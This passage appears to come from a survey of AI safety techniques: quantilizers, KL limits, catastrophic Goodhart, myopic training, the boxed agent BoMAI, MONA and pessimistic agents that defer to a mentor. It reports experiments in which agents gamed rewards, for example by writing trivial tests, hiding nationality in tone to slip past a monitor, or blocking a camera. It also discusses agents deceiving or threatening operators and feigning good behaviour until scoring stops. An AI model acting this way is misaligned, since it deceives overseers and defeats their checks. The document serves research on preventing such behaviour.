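They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, which earn the contemporary value, V₀. The agent then learns about its environment and chooses new probabilities for the same policies, so as to maximize

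λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the random choice).

The number λ represents optimization pressure. If λ is close to zero, the proxy has almost no effect on the agent's behavior, and if λ is very large, the KL term has almost no effect.

Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that for any positive number of bits K, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about the designer's preferences, and a positive λ, for which the agent earns more than V₀ on average. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies have some chance of differing in how well they turn out.

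Under very low optimization pressure, the agent slightly favors policies that score well on the proxy, and the true value changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy score. This helps if the two tend to rise together, even weakly. Under high pressure, the agent selects only the top-scoring policies, which may be the ones that the proxy overrates most.

But Theorem 3 establishes only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the gain over V₀ could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent this way, or by stopping its training early, limits the good it can do.

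### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL limit works depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of a huge error falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, as it does for gains and losses in financial markets.

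With heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, an agent can make its expected proxy reward arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, by making some wildly overrated action slightly more common. Suppose the base policy has probability 1/t³ of taking an action that the proxy overrates by more than t points. It then takes actions overrated by more than 1,000 points once in a billion times. Raising that to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward and produces about 0.22 bits of divergence from the base policy. The base policy takes actions overrated by more than a million points only once in 10^18 times, but the agent can gain the same 10 points by taking them once in 100,000 times, which produces only about 0.0004 bits of divergence. With light-tailed errors this doesn't work, because the divergence needed to raise an action to a given probability grows as fast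 as the action's error.

Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart," after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for their result, that the agent's true performance may be no better than the base policy's. The same mathematics is more worrying when applied to harm. If the harm from the base policy's actions is heavy-tailed, a policy with negligible KL divergence from the base policy can have enormous expected harm. The quantilizer's bound still limits expected harm in this case, as long as the base policy's average harm is finite.

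A quantilizer can still gain almost nothing over its base policy. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. If the agent picks in proportion to the base policy's probabilities, it is a quantilizer, and q is the share of the base policy's actions that pass the threshold. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected true value eventually falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because nearly every action that passes does so through error. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

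To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 passages written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1% of the time would diverge from its base policy by about 19 bits, for a gain of only about 0.02 points.

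These reward models do not seem to have the flaw, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the models are small and old. Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Leo Gao and two colleagues had already found that optimizing too hard against small reward models makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers such models overrate most also tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

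Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward then receives the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The discussion so far has assumed that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice, this policy is a model that imitates trustworthy people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to the model doesn't ensure that the agent stays close to the people the model imitates.

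Part of the problem is that KL divergence is not symmetric. Training penalizes an imitator for giving a low probability to something the person does, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to something the person would never do. Say the baker would never send a threat, but her imitator is uncertain and gives threats a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that sends threats at that rate has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the baker.

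The gap is most dangerous in situations the imitator has not seen. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and favors short ones, as AIXI does with hypotheses about its environment. Any hypothesis that fits the baker's past orders can be changed so that she behaves as before until some event E happens, after which she maximizes the proxy reward. If E has never happened, the changed hypothesis fits her record equally well. It is longer by Δ bits, the length of the code needed to describe E, the proxy reward and a search for a high-scoring plan. Its weight is therefore lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ.

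When E happens, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the baker maximizing the proxy reward from then on. An agent that switches to doing so therefore adds at most about Δ bits of divergence over the rest of its life. If Δ were 100 bits, an agent that places orders every night for ten years could make the switch under a limit averaging less than 0.03 bits a night.

More training data hardly helps, because there is always something simple that has not happened yet, such as the bakery's first order after a change of currency. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. So if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent can find plans that achieve it, only a tight limit on total divergence would stop the agent from following them, and more data would barely let the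 designers loosen that limit.

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the base policy. An agent was trained to write the teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by an automated sentiment model. Each 256-token transcript had a total KL allowance of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

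With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the sentiment model scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward every time. The teacher used much of its allowance early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

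A policy that always does something the base policy does once in 22,000 times diverges from it by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its divergence limit when measured against Mixtral, but exceeded it when measured against the people Mixtral imitates.

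This is decent evidence that an agent can use a KL allowance to adopt and keep a simple habit that no person has. It comes from only six runs, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little. The theorem relies on maximizing reward being simple enough to use little of that allowance, which, as they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test. The habit was also only a rude silence, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. Mixtral is far behind current models, which may imitate people more accurately but may also be better at exploiting whatever allowance they get.

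As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed a base policy that asks a person for help when it is unsure what that person would do, but had no practical way to build one for a language model.

### Measuring distance by the states an agent visits

A limit on actions can also fail because small changes add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a system that sets insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learns to give slightly less than the base policy at each step. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

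Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the ratio of the agent's frequency to the base policy's for each state and action, averaged over what the agent does, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it is much less sensitive to very large ratios.

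The table shows this difference for a single harmful plan that the proxy scores far above every other plan. Each limit is just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and each figure is the highest probability that the harmful plan can reach under that limit.

| Limit | Base policy picks the plan 1 time in 1,000 | Base policy picks it 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 times the base probability of any action | 1% | 0.001% |
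| χ² of at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 3.32 bits | 43% | 20% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If one measures gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With a correlation of r = 0.8 and a divergence of χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation, while a proxy gain below 0.6 standard deviations does not guarantee any improvement. Almost no limit on actions alone can give a guarantee like this. But a designer has to know the correlation to use this guarantee, whereas the quantilizer's harm bound can be used without knowing how good the proxy is.

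They tested the limits in five settings: the insulin task, a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a language model, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and an unlimited agent learned to block the on-ramps. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions |
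|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both kinds of limit prevented the collapse that the unlimited agents suffered. Basing the limit on states made a large difference in the insulin task, where the usual KL limit did no better than the base policy. It makes no difference for a chatbot that writes a single reply, where the gain from χ² was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

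These results somewhat overstate how well all the limits would work in practice, because the figures are for whichever strength worked best in each setting. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to estimate the divergence between states with a neural network, so their guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Trust, repetition and lost ability

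All of these limits carry over the faults of the base policy. A language model trained on the internet has learned from fraudsters as well as honest people, and if fraud scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make it ten times as common.

A good track record alone does not show that a base policy is safe. Ten years of nightly orders without a disaster comes to about 3,650 trials. On that evidence alone, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster is below about 0.08% a night. The bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is ten times higher, at about 0.8% a night, or about three disasters a year. The owner presumably has better reasons to think her orders are safe, but the designers of a more powerful system would need such reasons too.

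The bound also may not hold for the total harm from repeated choices if that harm depends on their combination. If each night's harm is separate from the others, the harms add up and the bound still holds for the total. But suppose the owner uses the cheapest supplier one night in ten, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks its orders by cost. It will use the cheapest supplier every night, and the others may go out of business. The chance that the owner would do this for even ten nights in a row is one in ten billion, so the quantilizer makes that sequence ten billion times as likely, even though it never makes any single order more than ten times as likely.

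One solution is to quantilize over whole plans. The agent could sample complete ordering plans for the month from the base policy and choose from the best tenth. The factor of ten then applies to the entire month, including any harm that builds up. However, the agent then gets only 3.32 bits of selection per month, instead of 3.32 bits every night.

The remaining question is how much ability a safe q permits. If the base policy's scores follow a bell curve, the average plan is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in the top 10%, 3.4 in the top 0.1%, and 4.9 in the top millionth. Going from the top 0.1% to the top millionth multiplies the permitted harm by 1,000 and raises the average proxy reward by about one and a half standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues hope their own cautious version of a KL limit will allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", but they see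 no way to get from there to the best possible performance.

For the hardest problems, even that may be optimistic. If nobody knows how to design a working fusion plant, an imitation of today's engineers might produce a good design once in 2^200 attempts. A quantilizer would need a q of about 2^(−200) to find one reliably, and the harm bound would then be worthless. Real engineers work in stages and learn from each result, and an agent could do the same by quantilizing over one experiment at a time. But the factors would then multiply across experiments, as they did with the suppliers.

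## Agents with a short time horizon

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent searches for a high-scoring plan. Designers could instead let the agent search without that limit but have it ignore all reward that arrives after a fixed time. Researchers call such an agent myopic. Gaining power usually means giving up some reward now to get more later, so an agent that ignores the later reward has no reason to give up the earlier reward.

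An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes its long-run return. If r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount rate, this is

long-run return = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …,

and the sum continues for as long as the agent runs. To make the agent myopic, designers divide its life into episodes and have it maximize

episodic return = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T,

where T is the last step of the current episode.

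Suppose the bakery's ordering agent will run for two nights. On the first night, it can either place a good order or spend most of the evening breaking into the file that holds its reward, which leaves time only for a poor order. If it breaks in, it can give itself 20 points on the second night.

| Choice on the first night | First night | Second night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a good order | 5 | 5 | 10 |
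| Break into the file | 1 | 20 | 21 |

An agent that counts both nights without discounting compares 21 with 10 and breaks in. If each night is a separate episode, the agent compares 1 with 5 and places the good order. It may understand that the file would be worth 20 points tomorrow, but it doesn't count tomorrow's points.

Heavy discounting is not a substitute for the cutoff. With γ = 0.1, the good order is worth 5.5 and the break-in is worth 3, so the agent chooses the good order. But if the file can hold 100 points, the break-in is worth 11, and the agent chooses that instead. A cutoff gives later reward zero weight, so the size of that reward makes no difference.

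The myopic agent does not avoid power as such. It would break in if it could do so within ten minutes and write in 20 points the same night. If two orders earned the same that night but one also gave it control of the file, it would have no reason to avoid that one.

### The boxed myopic agent

The example assumes that the break-in can't benefit the agent before the night ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a physical setting designed to guarantee this for a much more capable agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). BoMAI is a relative of AIXI that maximizes episodic return and runs on a computer in a sealed room.

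BoMAI acts by displaying short texts on a screen. A human operator in the room reads each text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its only door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of zero for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

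BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. A plan to take over the world would succeed too late to increase that reward. Unlike ordinary containment, the room makes escape worthless to the agent as well as difficult.

But the agent also has to believe that escape is worthless, and it has to learn from experience how its world works. During some episodes, mostly early ones, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions so that it can learn from them. In the others, the agent plans with whichever world model it currently finds most probable. As with the bakery's reward file, the agent can't learn from ordinary experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. If it believed its reward was the number in memory,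 it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed that number.

Cohen and colleagues try to break the tie with a penalty on memory. Each world model gets ℓ cells of memory for predicting what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. During an episode, a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens needs memory only for the room, while a model in which outside events affect the episode's reward needs memory for those events too. If that takes 20 more cells and β is 0.1, the second model's weight is lower by a factor of 10^20, other things being equal.

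The proof assumes that the dangerous models always need this extra memory. A model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that, among programs scoring above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. That fits the general idea that modeling a bigger system takes more memory, but it is far from a test of the assumption itself.

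### What the theorem leaves open

Given the assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign world models from some episode onward approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses it considers. Meeting this condition requires an enormous set of hypotheses, and nobody could run the algorithm as written.

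The theorem does not specify when that episode occurs. A smaller β makes the event more probable, but it also penalizes the true model, which needs memory to represent the room. The agent would then probably need more evidence to prefer the true model to smaller, less accurate ones. So the designers may have to accept a longer dangerous period in exchange for more confidence that it will end.

Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for this early period. They expect the agent to learn quickly that reward stops when the door opens, because the mentor can demonstrate this many times. The agent should take much longer to form a detailed picture of the outside world, which it never observes directly. So by the time it could plan a takeover, it should already believe that a takeover earns no reward.

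This is plausible, but it assumes that the agent's early world models are harmless as well as ignorant. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen paid prizes for objections to the proposal, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for one about a short program that simulates aliens who predict accurately. The agent might come to trust such a program because of its good predictions, and the aliens could then make a false one when it suited them. A February 2020 note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* reports that the published version uses a completely different prior, the one that penalizes memory. The guarantee still holds only in the limit, so the agent must first get through all the earlier episodes without a disaster.

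### The person who reads the output

The usual objection to containment is that a system can act through whoever reads its output, and this applies to BoMAI's operator too. The short horizon partly answers the objection, because BoMAI chooses its words for the reward the operator will enter in the next few minutes. Unlike an agent with long-term goals, it has no motive to get the operator to act for it next week. But it could still cause a disaster by winning approval for a flawed design, like the short-sighted fusion designer that flatters its reviewers.

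Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that it has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again. For example, operators could use the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument that its last proposal will fail. This view seems too optimistic for a proposal whose first failure would be catastrophic, though repeating the procedure many times before building anything could help.

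BoMAI might also threaten the operator with damage to the outside world unless it received a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can do damage only through the operator, who could prevent it by taking no action in the outside world. This works against a threat the operator recognizes, but it doesn't help an operator who has already accepted harmful advice as a good idea.

Giving zero reward once the operator leaves early creates a smaller problem. If the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, BoMAI gets more reward by saying "no," because an honest "yes" would make the operator leave, and BoMAI would receive no reward for the rest of the episode.

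### MONA: approval in place of results

BoMAI can only take on tasks that an operator can judge before the episode ends. In most valuable work, early steps matter because of what they make possible later. A purely myopic agent would not learn which early steps are worth taking.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team worked at Google DeepMind. When an ordinary agent takes action a in state s, it learns to maximize

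r(s, a) + the expected sum of discounted later rewards.

A MONA agent learns to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without looking at what the action actually led to.

In the bakery, the agent might ask the owner for permission to edit the waste log. An ordinary agent that later used this permission to record no waste would receive a high reward, and training would strengthen both the request and the edit. A MONA agent gets credit for the request only if the owner thinks, when she hears it, that the bakery would benefit. The next day's takings don't change that credit. The agent can still respond to events, because the owner judges each new step in light of what has happened so far.

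Farquhar and colleagues call schemes like this multi-step reward hacking, because the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. Their proof uses a diagram of causes and effects to check whether any path leads from the present action, through a later state, to something the agent is maximizing. Such paths exist for an ordinary agent but not for a MONA agent. A MONA agent's action can still affect the overseer's present judgment, so the agent has an incentive to make a bad step look good. MONA therefore doesn't help if the owner would wrongly approve of a single bad order.

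### The three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage multi-step hacks. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and each task had two steps. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the first step also received credit for the second step's reward.

The first experiment was in programming. The agent read a problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote code that had to pass those tests. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote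 a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower than the ordinary agent on the reward that both trained on, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In the second test, the agent assessed loan applications. It first summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

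MONA reached roughly that ceiling and the ordinary agent went well above it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality covertly through tone. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 with expenses of $61,113, but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

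Farquhar and colleagues present this as a case of an agent learning to evade a monitor. But in one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the agent earned reward *for* mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The result is still good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code between two steps, and that MONA removes the incentive for one, but it is weaker evidence that pressure from the monitor caused the concealment.

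The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid world with longer tasks. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. The agent earned a point per box, so it could score higher by parking a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes in. When approval was based on a perfect policy for the intended task, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

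The researchers also gave one agent the initial habit of always blocking the camera, and MONA training removed it. This shows that MONA can remove the hack from an agent that already uses it, as well as steer an agent away from discovering it.

Ordinary training was known to go wrong in all three settings. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a fourth, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions and could gain by agreeing who would win each one. The agents given ordinary training tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The tests show that MONA can block a multi-step hack that ordinary training would otherwise learn, but they don't measure how often such hacks arise in practice.

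### The price in performance

MONA will almost always earn less training reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not maximize total reward. Whether this is a real loss depends on how good the reward is. In the programming test, the reward was flawed, and the agent that earned less of it wrote better programs.

A MONA agent misses both harmful and brilliant plans that people can't follow, because a human overseer wouldn't approve of them in advance. It can miss brilliant plans even when the reward is exactly right, as the reward for winning is in Go. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned this "Move 37", because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

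However, MONA need not be limited to human performance. If the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, a MONA agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate does at least as well as the expert. If the overseer could correctly estimate how well a perfect player would do, the agent would play perfectly. No real overseer could supply the estimates these results depend on for a hard task. In Camera Dropbox, when the researchers added noise to the approval, the one-step agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well.

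An overseer could make better estimates by looking at results, but this makes hacking possible again. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and nationality again influenced the decisions. Even a forecast can allow hacking if the forecaster is shrewd enough. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward, and bid up the approval without explaining why.

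Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people could no longer check. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still catch and fix reward hacking as it appeared.

### An extension from 2026

A practical version of MONA would probably have to learn its approval from examples, since people can't score every step themselves. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in the grid world. It also reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural network agent. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while MONA with perfect approval ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. These figures are therefore not an independent replication.

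The new experiments replaced perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to distinguish intended behavior from hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back, so the experiments don't show whether learned approval is safe. Heath also did not repeat the two tests with language models, which matter more for current systems.

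### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted motives?

BoMAI is myopic by definition, because its algorithm maximizes only episodic return. Developers can't run that algorithm, so they train neural networks instead. MONA's rule determines which behavior the training strengthens, but not what goals the trained network ends up with. The same distinction applies to the argument about whether trained systems pursue reward.

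Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system might pursue multi-step hacks even though MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for them, for example because its developers had given it a character with goals of its own. They cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training because a system may learn to optimize for itself while it works. Short-sighted training can produce long-range behavior. For example, language models that learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time still write coherent paragraphs.

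Using approval makes the problem harder. Say the bakery's owner approves of steps that she expects to help the business over the coming year. An agent that wants only tonight's approval will propose those steps, but so will an agent that wants the bakery to dominate the town in ten years and has worked out that it must please her in the meantime. Both get the same scores, so the owner can't tell from them which agent she has. The second agent might stop behaving well as soon as she stopped scoring it.

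Even if MONA produces the second kind of agent, it still has some advantage over training on results. MONA never reinforces a plan merely because it worked, so the agent would have less practice at schemes that the owner could not see through. This lack of practice is a much weaker safeguard than indifference to the future.

There is little direct evidence either way. The agent that unlearned its camera-blocking habit shows that MONA can remove far-sighted behavior from a small network in a simple world. A better test of motive would put a trained agent in an unfamiliar setting and offer it a large later gain for giving up some approval now. None of the three tests did this. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests that developers might one day obtain myopia by training only on short-term feedback, and groups this with other breakthroughs it half-jokingly calls "miracles."

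### Tasks that last for hours or days

Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of its individual replies already follow something close to MONA's rule. They depart from it when they train an agent on long tasks and reward the final result.

Long tasks give developers a practical reason to score individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a research survey, reports that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks get longer, and that providing feedback on individual steps has become a central technical problem. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) describes a similar approach to long pieces of writing, which splits a text into segments and trains the model with feedback on each one. Its stated purpose is better writing, so short-horizon training may sometimes improve performance.

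But feedback on steps is not enough to make an agent myopic. The ordinary agents in the MONA tests had such feedback too, and they hacked because their earlier steps also got credit for later rewards. Some newer methods give this credit deliberately. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the value of each step with information that becomes available only after the task has ended. This is a sensible way to train an agent to succeed, but MONA forbids it because the first step of a successful hack would get credit for the hack. Developers are thus building much of what MONA needs, but if training on results makes their agents more capable, they have a commercial reason to keep doing it.

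Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents on long tasks. To apply it to a task that lasts for days, developers would have to divide the work into steps and have someone judge each step. This might work, since a person is probably harder to fool about one step than about the result of several weeks' work. An AI system could do most of the judging, but developers would then have to trust that system's foresight.

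Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Designers can also choose an intermediate horizon, so that the agent counts its rewards over the next few steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made hacking more likely. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely have a longer horizon. Real designers won't know how many steps the shortest dangerous plan takes, and the number is likely to fall as agents become more capable. If an agent can do serious damage with a single command, a short horizon won't prevent it unless the overseer recognizes that the command is dangerous.

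## Pessimistic agents that defer to a human mentor

Designers could also let an agent plan far ahead but make it wary of anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent, which judges each plan by the worst case among the hypotheses it considers plausible. If every plan could be disastrous, the agent lets a trusted mentor choose. The designers don't need to list the possible disasters in advance, or even know how to describe them.

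### How the agent decides

The agent has a list of world models, which may be infinite. Each has a weight, the agent's probability that the model is true, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. It also keeps a weighted list of models of its mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes world models from the top of the list, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".
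2. It values every possible policy by the worst of those models. A policy's value in a model is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best worst-case value is Y = max over policies of (min over the chosen models of the policy's value).
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
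4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example from between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy that achieved Y.

Because Z can be very small, the agent has some chance of deferring whenever the mentor looks even slightly better, and the chance grows with the gap.

Suppose a new supplier offers the bakery cheap flour for a year if it pays in advance. The agent has two world models. In one, with weight 0.9, the supplier is honest and accepting the offer is worth 1. In the other, with weight 0.1, the supplier is a fraud and accepting is worth 0. The owner's usual order is worth 0.6 in both. An agent that maximized expected value would compare 0.9 with 0.6 and accept. For simplicity, assume that the pessimistic agent's only alternative to accepting is to order nothing, which is worth 0.

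| Belief the agent must cover | Models it considers | Y | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Honest supplier only, since 0.9 > 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 can't exceed 1 + Z, so the agent pays |
| 95% | Both, since 0.9 < 0.95 | 0 | Y = 0, so the owner decides |

In the 95% case, the agent defers because of the condition Y = 0. Without that condition, it would defer only if Z were below 0.6, which happens 30% of the time if Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

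Cohen and Hutter's full agent considers every policy, including the owner's usual order. If this order were worth 0.6 in both models, Y would be 0.6, and the 95% agent would place the order itself without deferring, but it still wouldn't pay the new supplier.

### The two guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world models include the true environment and that its mentor models include the mentor's true policy. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive number. Its world models can predict a reward of zero, but it never receives one.

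Their performance guarantee compares the pessimistic policy π^β with the mentor's policy π^m. Let V(π) be the value of policy π in the true environment, given everything that has happened up to step t. With probability 1,

lim inf (V(π^β) − V(π^m)) ≥ 0 as t → ∞.

So, with probability 1, the pessimistic policy does at least as well as the mentor in the limit. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to 0 with probability 1.

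The proof relies on what the agent learns. World models that keep making wrong predictions lose weight and drop out of the set, until every remaining model makes the same predictions as the true one. As long as the mentor seems to be doing better, the agent occasionally hands over control, so it learns what the mentor's policy leads to and can then follow that policy itself.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

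The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is any set of situations, each consisting of the history so far and the action that comes next. "The bakery pays a new supplier in advance" is an event in this sense. A program must be able to recognize E within limits on time and memory, which the designers set when they choose the list of world models. Then there is a constant c_E > 0 such that, with probability at least

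1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

the following holds at every step: if E has not happened yet, it does not happen now, unless the mentor chose the action. Here w(μ) is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true model μ. As β approaches 1, so does the probability.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter construct a doomsday model that matches the true model until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Because the two models make the same predictions before E, observations up to then can't reduce c_E, the ratio of the doomsday model's weight to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model is always in the set the agent considers, so any action that would bring about E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if it has no other.

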